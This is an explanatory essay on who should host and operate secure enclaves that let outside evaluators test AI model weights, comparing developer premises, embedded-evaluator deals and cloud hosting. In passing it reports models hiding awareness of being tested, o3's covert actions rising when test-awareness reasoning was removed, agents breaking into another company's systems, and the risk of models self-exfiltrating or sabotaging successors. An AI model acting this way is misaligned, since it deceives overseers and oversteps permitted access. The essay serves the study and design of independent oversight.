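# Who should host and operate enclaves that give outsiders access to AI model weights

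## What an enclave for model weights is, and which roles have to be assigned

An enclave for AI model weights is a closed computing environment in which outsiders can work on a company's model but cannot take it away. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers keep their most capable models on machines they control, and customers can only send text in and receive text back. That is enough for most purposes, but some tests require a look inside the model. An enclave is one way to allow this for evaluators, meaning outside people or organisations that test or study the model for an audit or for research.

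An enclave needs a host and an operator. The main candidates for these roles are the model's developer, a commercial cloud company, a nonprofit intermediary, a national laboratory and a government safety institute (a public body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI).

### Weights, and why developers guard them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for doing arithmetic with them. The model acquires its weights in training. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. A computer needs the weights in unencrypted form to produce an answer, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still far too slow. Somebody's machine therefore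 has to hold the unencrypted weights, which raises the question of who should have custody of them.

A copy of the weights is complete, so whoever has one can run the model without having paid to train it and without the developer's filters, and no one can take the copy back. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) attributes developers' caution to the capital invested in the weights, the intellectual property in them, and capabilities that could serve harmful ends as well as useful ones. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) points out that even the size of the weights or of the code that serves them may reveal something to a competitor.

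### What prompts cannot reach

An evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies has black-box access. White-box access means being able to read, and sometimes change, the weights and the computations inside the model. (Usage varies: Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, also count training data and development documents under white-box access.)

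The clearest reason to look inside a model is that it may recognise a test and behave better because of it. A reader can catch this when the model writes its suspicion into its visible reasoning, but it does not always do so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which found stated awareness of testing at a rate of 0.8 per cent and unstated awareness at 6.5 per cent. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have missed the unstated kind, which Anthropic found by reading activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer.

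In steering, the tester finds the model's internal pattern associated with "this is a test", suppresses it, and runs the test again. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. A third task is to retrain the model under a rule the evaluator chooses, to see whether a dangerous ability that seems absent is only dormant.

Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in more access, but these results come from a developer's own staff, who had no need to argue for it. Some deep tests don't require the weights. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the model o3. When the testers deleted passages that described the situation as a possible test, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Editing the reasoning requires more access than an ordinary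 customer has, but a developer could offer it through a special interface.

### Levels of access

How much access outsiders need depends on their work. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) built a taxonomy of access to closed models, and they reviewed the literature and interviewed researchers to find out which kinds researchers needed. They found that lack of access often held research back, but the kind of access missing varied greatly between research areas. They recommended a dedicated research interface that would give outsiders the minimum access sufficient for their work.

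Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) have since proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to evaluate it.

- Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box. The evaluator sends prompts, reads the model's raw reasoning, can switch off the safety filters and can query versions without safety training, for at least 20 business days.
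- Access Level 2 (AL2) is grey-box. It adds retraining on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, and log-probabilities, which are a numerical record of how likely the model rated each word.
- Access Level 3 (AL3) is white-box. It adds full access to activations and to gradients (the signals that show how each weight would have to change to alter an output), retraining under a custom rule, and more than 20 business days. The developer also hands over full internal test reports and a detailed account of the training data.

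AL1 needs an ordinary interface rather than an enclave, unless the evaluator wants to hide the test questions from the developer. In that case they need mutual secrecy, so that the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the tests. AL2 is a borderline case. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer it today, and they list enclaves among the suitable safeguards, along with controlled interfaces and non-disclosure agreements. Even AL2 calls for some caution, because researchers can work out parts of a closed model's architecture from log-probabilities alone.

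An enclave matters most at AL3, because a determined evaluator with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even weights. Charnock and colleagues therefore make this level depend partly on reliable privacy-preserving tools becoming available. They also mention two other ways to provide access, an interface on the developer's own servers and evaluation on site. Both keep the weights with the developer, so choosing either means choosing the developer as host.

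### Hardware and procedure

Auditors use the term "clean room" for much the same thing as an enclave. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the term to environments with either physical or logical isolation, and enclaves also come in these two kinds.

A hardware-enforced enclave relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that the owner of the machine cannot read what runs inside. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists two further components, which are narrow channels for input and output and attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating exactly which software is running. Trask and colleagues explain that the operator of the machines and the maker of the chip could still defeat the enclave together, so users have to trust them not to collude.

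A procedural enclave relies on physical security and rules. Evaluators work in a secured room, perhaps with an escort and after a background check. They use temporary accounts on machines without wireless connections, and a log records what they do. Other industries have long worked this way. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists long legal negotiations, visits to secure facilities and limits on the permitted questions as reasons why these older methods are hard to scale.

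The building matters even when the hardware is good. Designers built trusted execution environments to resist software attacks, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that they are not secure by design against someone with physical access to the machine. Users therefore have to judge the building's security separately from the attestation. For the most dangerous models, a serious enclave will probably need both secure hardware and a secure building.

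### One evaluation, step by step

The following sequence combines the key-handling design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the double-blind procedure of Trask and colleagues. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote only about running a model, not retraining it or studying its internals, but key handling need not differ much for those uses.

The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to storage near the enclave. The storage needs no special protection because the encrypted file is useless without the key.

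The next step, attestation, relies on secret numbers put in the chip at the factory. The chip's manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check a signature made with them. As the enclave starts, it computes a fingerprint of each layer of software, and the chip signs the list to produce a report. The developer and the evaluator each request this report, adding a fresh random number so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. They then compare the fingerprints with the ones they expect. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same program, either side can compute the expected fingerprints itself. Without this check, a party that built the enclave software alone could slip in a function that leaks the other side's secrets.

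The enclave now needs the key that decrypts the weights. It has generated a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and the signed report includes the public one. A key service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it to the enclave. Only this particular enclave, running this particular software, can recover the decryption key, and the weights become readable only inside its protected memory.

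The evaluator then submits the test questions and the code that will run them, and the developer submits the code that runs the model. In Trask and colleagues' design, nothing runs until both sides have approved it. Either side can redact part of its code if the software confirms that the hidden lines call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

Finally, the results leave the enclave. For a simple benchmark, these may be a handful of scores. White-box work is harder because activations are large and informative, and somebody has to decide how much of them an evaluator may take out. When the work is over, the enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the key to its memory.

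### Seven roles

Those steps involve seven jobs, which can be split between organisations. Suppose a developer called Halden is about to release a model. A testing group called Ferry Lane has 3,000 private prompts and wants to read the model's activations to see whether the model recognises tests without mentioning this in its output. The table shows two ways of arranging the same evaluation.

| Role | What the role involves | Mostly one body | Five bodies |
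|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Owns or controls the building and the machines | Halden | Cloud company |
| Operator | Runs the enclave day to day, admits users, loads software | Halden | Nonprofit |
| Key-holder | Can release the key that decrypts the weights | Halden | Halden |
| Approver of code | Decides which programs may run | Halden | Halden and Ferry Lane, jointly |
| Reviewer of outputs | Decides what may leave (often the operator's job) | Halden | Nonprofit |
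| Evaluator | Designs the test and interprets the results | Ferry Lane | Ferry Lane |
| Payer | Covers machines and staff | Halden | Charitable foundation |

In the first arrangement, Halden keeps every role except the testing itself. It can also bring in Ferry Lane's staff as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The work can start quickly, and the weights never leave Halden. But Halden decides which code runs and sees the findings first, so Ferry Lane has to hope that Halden won't object to an awkward result.

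With five bodies, no single one can both read the weights and hold back the findings. But the arrangement needs more contracts, and more parties can stop the work by withdrawing. It is also less obvious which body is the custodian, the one answerable for the copy of the weights in the enclave. The custodian is usually whoever acts as host and operator. Here the cloud company owns the machines and the nonprofit runs them, so the contracts have to settle which of them answers for a leak.

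In the design of Trask and colleagues, the party that launches and pays for the enclave has no privilege except to switch it off. The party that holds the key has more power, and how much depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could rewrite the rules and decrypt the weights. A service on the developer's own machine avoids that danger but is harder to build well. The third option is to run the service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a RAND report on securing weights as effectively requiring this for the most dangerous models.

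### How far practice lags

Most of the technology already exists. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic supplied a model, AISI supplied biology questions and the code to run them, and the nonprofit OpenMined supplied the enclave software. Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was loaded. The model was GPT-2, which was already old, and both it and the questions were public, so the trial tested the procedure without putting any secrets at risk. In 2026, Google let outsiders run private prompts on a small Gemini model in a cloud enclave, which did involve real secrets.

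White-box work is less advanced. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil sells enclave services, describe a test in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain read the internals of GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion weights, inside an enclave. The enclave slowed the work by a third or slightly more, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in ordinary use. That slowdown is tolerable for an audit, but anyone can download GLM-5.1, so its developer had no weights to protect. For closed models, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* judges the underlying hardware ready for use. The layer that would show evaluators a model's internal signals without revealing its weights still needs to be built and tested.

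In practice, evaluators get less access. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Trask and colleagues say that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees, so the two accounts may not differ much. Evaluators also get little time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As late as September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) found that most outside evaluations had given no access to developers' live internal systems. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing overhead.

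### Five tests for a custodian

If the obstacles are now largely institutional, the choice of custodian matters a good deal, and five tests apply to every candidate.

Developer trust matters because much outside evaluation is still voluntary, and a custodian that developers refuse to deal with will have no weights to host. Evaluator independence, which is in tension with developer trust, depends on whether the custodian, or anyone with influence over it, could read the tests in advance, narrow them, or delay the results. Legal exposure concerns who pays and who can be taken to court if the weights leak or an evaluator misuses the model.

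National security is a criterion because the enclave may have to withstand a foreign intelligence service, and because some tests, such as those on biological weapons, use material that a government will not show to a private company. The last criterion is cost, which covers machines, guards and specialist staff. It also covers whether the funder gains influence over the findings.

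## The case for the developer's own premises

The company that made a model already has the weights, the machines to run them and the staff who understand both, so an outside evaluator could come in and start work. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host evaluators on their own premises. Their terms show how much access a developer will give when it hosts and operates the enclave and also holds the keys.

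### What a developer can offer

Advocates first argue that hosting on the developer's premises is more secure. Every organisation that holds a copy of the weights adds a building to guard and staff to vet. Developers run many copies to serve customers, but if evaluators work on site, no copy passes into another organisation's custody. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues, in part, that embedding evaluators can deepen their access while keeping it under stronger security controls.

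Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its six-level confidentiality policy as mainly a guard against leaks in conversation and infrastructure. That may be enough for documents and login details, but a full copy of a leading model would be much harder to protect.

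A developer's defences have weaknesses too. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result from a similar exercise at OpenAI. Flaws in agent monitoring don't show that the weights were exposed, but they are a reason not to take in-house security on trust. Outsiders found them only because the companies gave them access.

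Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. These are already on the developer's own machines, along with the training code and the testing tools. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes up two terabytes. An evaluator who wanted to compare fifty checkpoints in an outside enclave would need the developer to send 100 terabytes of its most valuable data there.

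The strongest argument for the developer's own premises is that evaluators need to see things that are not in the weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Serious trouble can start earlier, while the company uses an unreleased model for its own work. A misaligned model might set itself running somewhere without authorisation, or tamper with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do when they see something worrying. Testing a finished model in an outside enclave would reveal none of this. An auditor who examined one component, such as the finished model, and drew a conclusion about the whole would be making what *Frontier AI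 Auditing* calls an abstraction error.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Reuters, they planned to spend two days there but spent six over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps. People on site could spot what was missing and ask for it, but they still depended on OpenAI to provide it.

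Anthropic compares embedding to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites a TechCrunch report. The comparison is a good one in that an examiner who is always in the building learns what to ask for. It works less well on staffing. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, in comments published by Global Security Mag, that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, while six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the reading. The comparison also fails on power, because an AI developer can choose and dismiss the people it embeds, while a bank can do neither with its examiners, who answer to a public authority.

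### Anthropic's terms

The current arrangements go back to September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match the commitment, and OpenAI then issued a statement supporting "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that included independent evaluation among its four measures but didn't specify how it should work.

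Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it will show that information to evaluators and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

Under the main terms Reuters reported, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. According to UA.News, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share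 information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second.

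SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, is on the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider wider access and publication rights afterwards. The position of Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, is less clear. In September Anthropic named it the first embedded evaluator, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that its staff would have employee-like access. By mid-October, though, Anthropic was describing all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access.

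METR set out its own conditions the day before Anthropic's announcement. Reuters lists private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The right to dispute redactions goes a long way towards meeting the last condition. The interview condition is met less fully, since encouraging employees to talk does not guarantee that they can do so in private.

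It is too early to judge the results. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but by then it had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered an earlier report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could therefore already see confidential documents on request. Embedding should add the chance to come across things it would not have known to request.

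### Whether the access includes the weights

"Employee-level access" need not include the weights. A company can let staff run a model, read its training logs and study incident reports without letting them open the weights file. Reuters does not mention the weights in its account of METR's terms, and the comparison with Anthropic's risk assessment teams doesn't settle whether METR's access includes them unless we know whether those teams can open them.

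The exclusion of model architecture suggests that METR cannot read the weights. Weights are stored as large tables of numbers, and anyone with the raw file could infer much of the architecture from the number and dimensions of those tables. However, an earlier version of the Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, gives "certain model architecture details" as grounds for redaction. If so, METR might be allowed to see the architecture but not publish it, and direct work on the weights would be possible. Because the two versions conflict, they don't establish that METR has white-box access.

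OpenAI's language is more specific. Its assessors may receive "model checkpoints", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and a checkpoint is a set of weights. But the word covers more than one kind of access. METR's access in its project at OpenAI includes "sampling relevant checkpoints", according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Sampling a checkpoint means having it produce output, which an evaluator can do without seeing the weights.

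Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, comes closest to white-box work. It is the only outside group whose brief plainly includes model internals, and its researchers will analyse them in OpenAI's models with Goodfire's own software. But its role is also the least like an auditor's, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's research staff, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work.

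### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. Each has its own subject and terms.

Apollo is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access.

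The fullest public account of the conditions is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, a large number of past transcripts and safety documentation. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

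Mowshowitz concludes that the programme is welcome, with credible partners and useful investigations, but does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, and OpenAI has conceded part of it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a footnote in the announcement acknowledged that METR's work would be less extensive than METR's own proposal. That proposal had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

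In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to an NPR report carried in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce has an understanding with OpenAI that a broader assessment will follow in early 2027, though the details are not final.

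### Who chooses the evaluators

Both developers choose who comes in. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI can also review and approve each member of the team, with screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Any company would have to screen outsiders before giving them access to its most sensitive systems. The worry is that a developer could use screening to keep out people likely to criticize it. The choices of evaluators so far are evidence against this, since METR and Apollo have both published uncomfortable findings about the companies that now host them. But neither developer is obliged to choose as well next time.

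The pool of evaluators is also small. NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. It also said that working with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. A different host would not remove these ties, because the same people would do the testing.

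Commercial ties are easier to avoid. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture appears to fail that test, because it and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025 to promote Anthropic's products to companies. Anthropic will also pay directly for Faculty's evaluation work.

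Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet these criteria, because a consulting firm of its size need not depend on any one partner. But a firm can have a strong interest in keeping a partner happy without depending on it, which is presumably why the letter set a stricter rule. NPR noted that the two companies did not address the potential conflict in their press releases.

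### Who sets the scope

Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the report that HeadTopics carried. In that report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

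These limits weaken the main argument for working on site. Evaluators go there partly to learn things that aren't in any document, and if they can speak only to approved contacts, they won't hear from employees who have concerns but whom nobody thought to approve.

Evaluators respond by publishing the limits they worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its conditions publicly as essential to the agreement. Transluce will likewise report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This keeps readers from thinking the evaluation was complete, and it puts some pressure on OpenAI because each refusal will be published, but it doesn't give Transluce the missing evidence.

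Embedding looks clearly better for giving evaluators enough time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's model Astra from outside for five business days before its release, but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Transluce's six weeks come to about 30 business days before subtracting holidays, and Apollo's four months come to far more.

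### Who controls what the public reads

The September promises nearly failed over publication rights. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff might take what they learned to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in some of the talks, and a week later it announced the terms, which gave it no veto over publication.

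Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms until it had a working relationship with them. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacted confidential information and allowed evaluators to disclose that it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

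The companies' fear is reasonable because details of how a developer trained a model can help a competitor copy it as well as help an evaluator judge its safety. Anthropic's compromise handles this fairly well by limiting redactions to narrow categories and letting METR object publicly. But nobody rules on disputes. If METR says a redacted passage mattered and Anthropic disagrees, readers have to decide whom to believe.

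OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly fills that gap. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions there. However, the agreement forbids Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so those results will reach the committee but not the public. This is a serious restriction, because the best reason for embedding evaluators is that danger can arise before release.

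Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule guards against publishing rumours, but it also means that when an employee gives a warning, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

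### Watching the evaluators, and sending them home

Reuters reported that the measures under discussion in October included having laboratory employees observe the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at a second at the same time. It did not report whether the final terms included either measure. Both would make it harder to carry secrets to a rival. Observation would also show the developer which leads the evaluators were following, and employees might speak less freely in front of a colleague. Even without an observer, evaluators who use the company's laptops have little assurance that their test questions stay private.

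The developer's power to end the arrangement may matter more than anything in the contracts. No American law requires these evaluations, and according to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies therefore "have all the bargaining power".

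The investigation at OpenAI in the summer offers direct evidence of the effect, which occurred without OpenAI having to threaten anyone. METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually received and stood by their findings. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said they had worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this worry had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

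Both companies have made public promises, and a sudden end to METR's access would be news, so the threat of embarrassment is probably enough to prevent a developer from openly expelling its evaluators. It offers less protection against a contract that quietly lapses or a second phase with a smaller scope. In September, evaluators published a letter of minimum conditions, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The conditions include protection from retaliation, which only legislation or a binding contract could provide.

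### METR's terms against an auditor's standard

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors that included some METR staff, appeared in January 2026, before any of these agreements, and provides a standard that neither side wrote for them. Its requirements include deep access, in proportion to the scope of the audit, and several safeguards of independence. The table compares the main requirements with METR's terms at Anthropic.

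| Requirement | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Access to model internals | Doubtful, since architecture is off limits |
| Access to training processes, computing allocation and governance records | Probably substantial, if it matches what the risk assessment teams see |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information; no reported guarantee of privacy |
| Auditor defines the criteria | Yes, by Anthropic's account of how it treats established evaluators |
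| Company can correct errors without undue influence on conclusions | Largely met: no veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| Disclosure of financial relationships | Largely met: METR discloses its ties and says it takes no payment for its risk assessments |
| Standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor | Not met: Anthropic chooses the evaluator and assigns the tier |
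| Cooling-off periods for staff who move between industry and auditing | None reported |

METR does better on access and publication than on the rules that would protect it from its host. The gaps in access also look easier to close. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could let one or two of the six METR employees see the architecture under those conditions. Anthropic cannot fix the standard terms by itself, because they have to apply to its competitors too.

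The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. It places the best practice as of January 2026 at the first level and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. METR's terms at Anthropic fit that description fairly well, while OpenAI's agreements fit it less well because each is confined to one part of the company's work.

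At the fourth level, an auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. The paper considers the top two levels infeasible for now, wherever the audit takes place. Ruling out deception is especially hard on the developer's premises, because an auditor who relies on the developer's laptops and logs cannot easily prove that the model under test is the one the company uses.

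## The case for a commercial cloud

Developers already run closed models on other companies' machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate clouds, networks of large data centres whose computers they rent out, and sell access to AI models from there. Putting weights in a cloud enclave would therefore be a smaller change for a developer than it seems. The evaluator would no longer have to work in the developer's offices and rely on the developer's laptops and logs.

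### Weights that clouds already hold

Amazon rents out AI models through a service called Bedrock. According to *Data protection*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Amazon keeps a separate account for each developer's models in every region where Bedrock operates. After the developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the software for running and training it into these accounts. Amazon's staff own and run the accounts, and the developer cannot enter them or see customers' prompts or the model's replies.

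Amazon is thus both host and operator for these models. Anthropic sells its Claude models this way, and OpenAI announced in April 2026 that its own models were coming to Bedrock, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Joins Amazon Bedrock After New Agreement With Microsoft*. The new agreement lets OpenAI serve its products from any cloud. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and keeps a licence to its models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, which predates the change, the intellectual property open to Microsoft included model weights. Microsoft therefore has rights of its own in what it stores for OpenAI.

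Anthropic even rents machines from a direct competitor. According to its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has committed to spending up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, over terms that run into 2029. To run Claude on those machines, Anthropic has to load the weights into them. Renting a machine gives the tenant more control than handing a model to Amazon, because the tenant can choose the software. Still, Anthropic has evidently found acceptable terms for using a rival's data centre.

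Amazon already holds a copy of any model offered on Bedrock, which weakens the argument that keeping evaluators on the developer's premises avoids giving another organisation custody of the weights. The argument is stronger for unreleased models and for checkpoints saved during training, although a developer that trains on rented machines already keeps those in another organisation's building.

A cloud could also help prove that the model under test is the one customers use, which is hard to do on the developer's premises. If the same cloud served the model and hosted the enclave, it could compute a fingerprint of the weights in each place and show the evaluator that the two match. The developer would have to agree, and the evaluator would have to trust the cloud's calculation, but the cloud has less reason than the developer to swap one model for another.

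### Renting an enclave for a week

A commercial cloud is practical because it already has the machines. Google, for instance, sells trusted execution environments as a standard product under the name "confidential computing", and *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) described an expansion of the range in June 2026. An evaluator can rent such a machine for only the days it needs, while a nonprofit or government that bought its own machines would have to find enough evaluations to keep them in use.

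Other fields have begun to use the product for similar tests. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that in August 2026, Google and the industry consortium MLCommons opened a service that tests medical AI models on patient data. The tests don't require the hospital to reveal its patients' records or the model's maker to reveal its code.

Amazon's terms show that even ordinary cloud service hides an evaluator's questions from the developer. An enclave is meant to hide them from the cloud provider too, which ordinary service does not reliably do. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a security model of "zero operator access", but with exceptions that depend on the AI model. For some models, the developer requires Amazon's staff to review what customers send and receive, according to the European edition of AWS's *Data retention*. An evaluator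 who sends thousands of questions about pathogens should expect to attract that review.

### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind on a closed model in August 2026. If an evaluator's questions reach the developer, they may end up in the training data of a later model, which will then score well without being any safer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compared this to a student seeing an exam in advance. Trask and colleagues, in their technical paper on the pilot, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

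Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google Cloud supplied the machine. OpenMined, a nonprofit that had tried the method on public material in 2024, supplied the software, PySyft. Two evaluators tested the model, one after the other. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first, using questions from MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

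AVERI's questions came from the AILuminate benchmark's reserve, which no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons had bound the suppliers to secrecy and had not shared the questions widely even within its own working groups.

The procedure follows the usual sequence for an enclave: attestation, encrypted upload, approval of the code by both sides, the test and shutdown. Before it starts, the developer can publish a mock version of the model's interface so that the evaluator can write and debug its code without using the real model. The two sides also agree whether one or both will receive the results.

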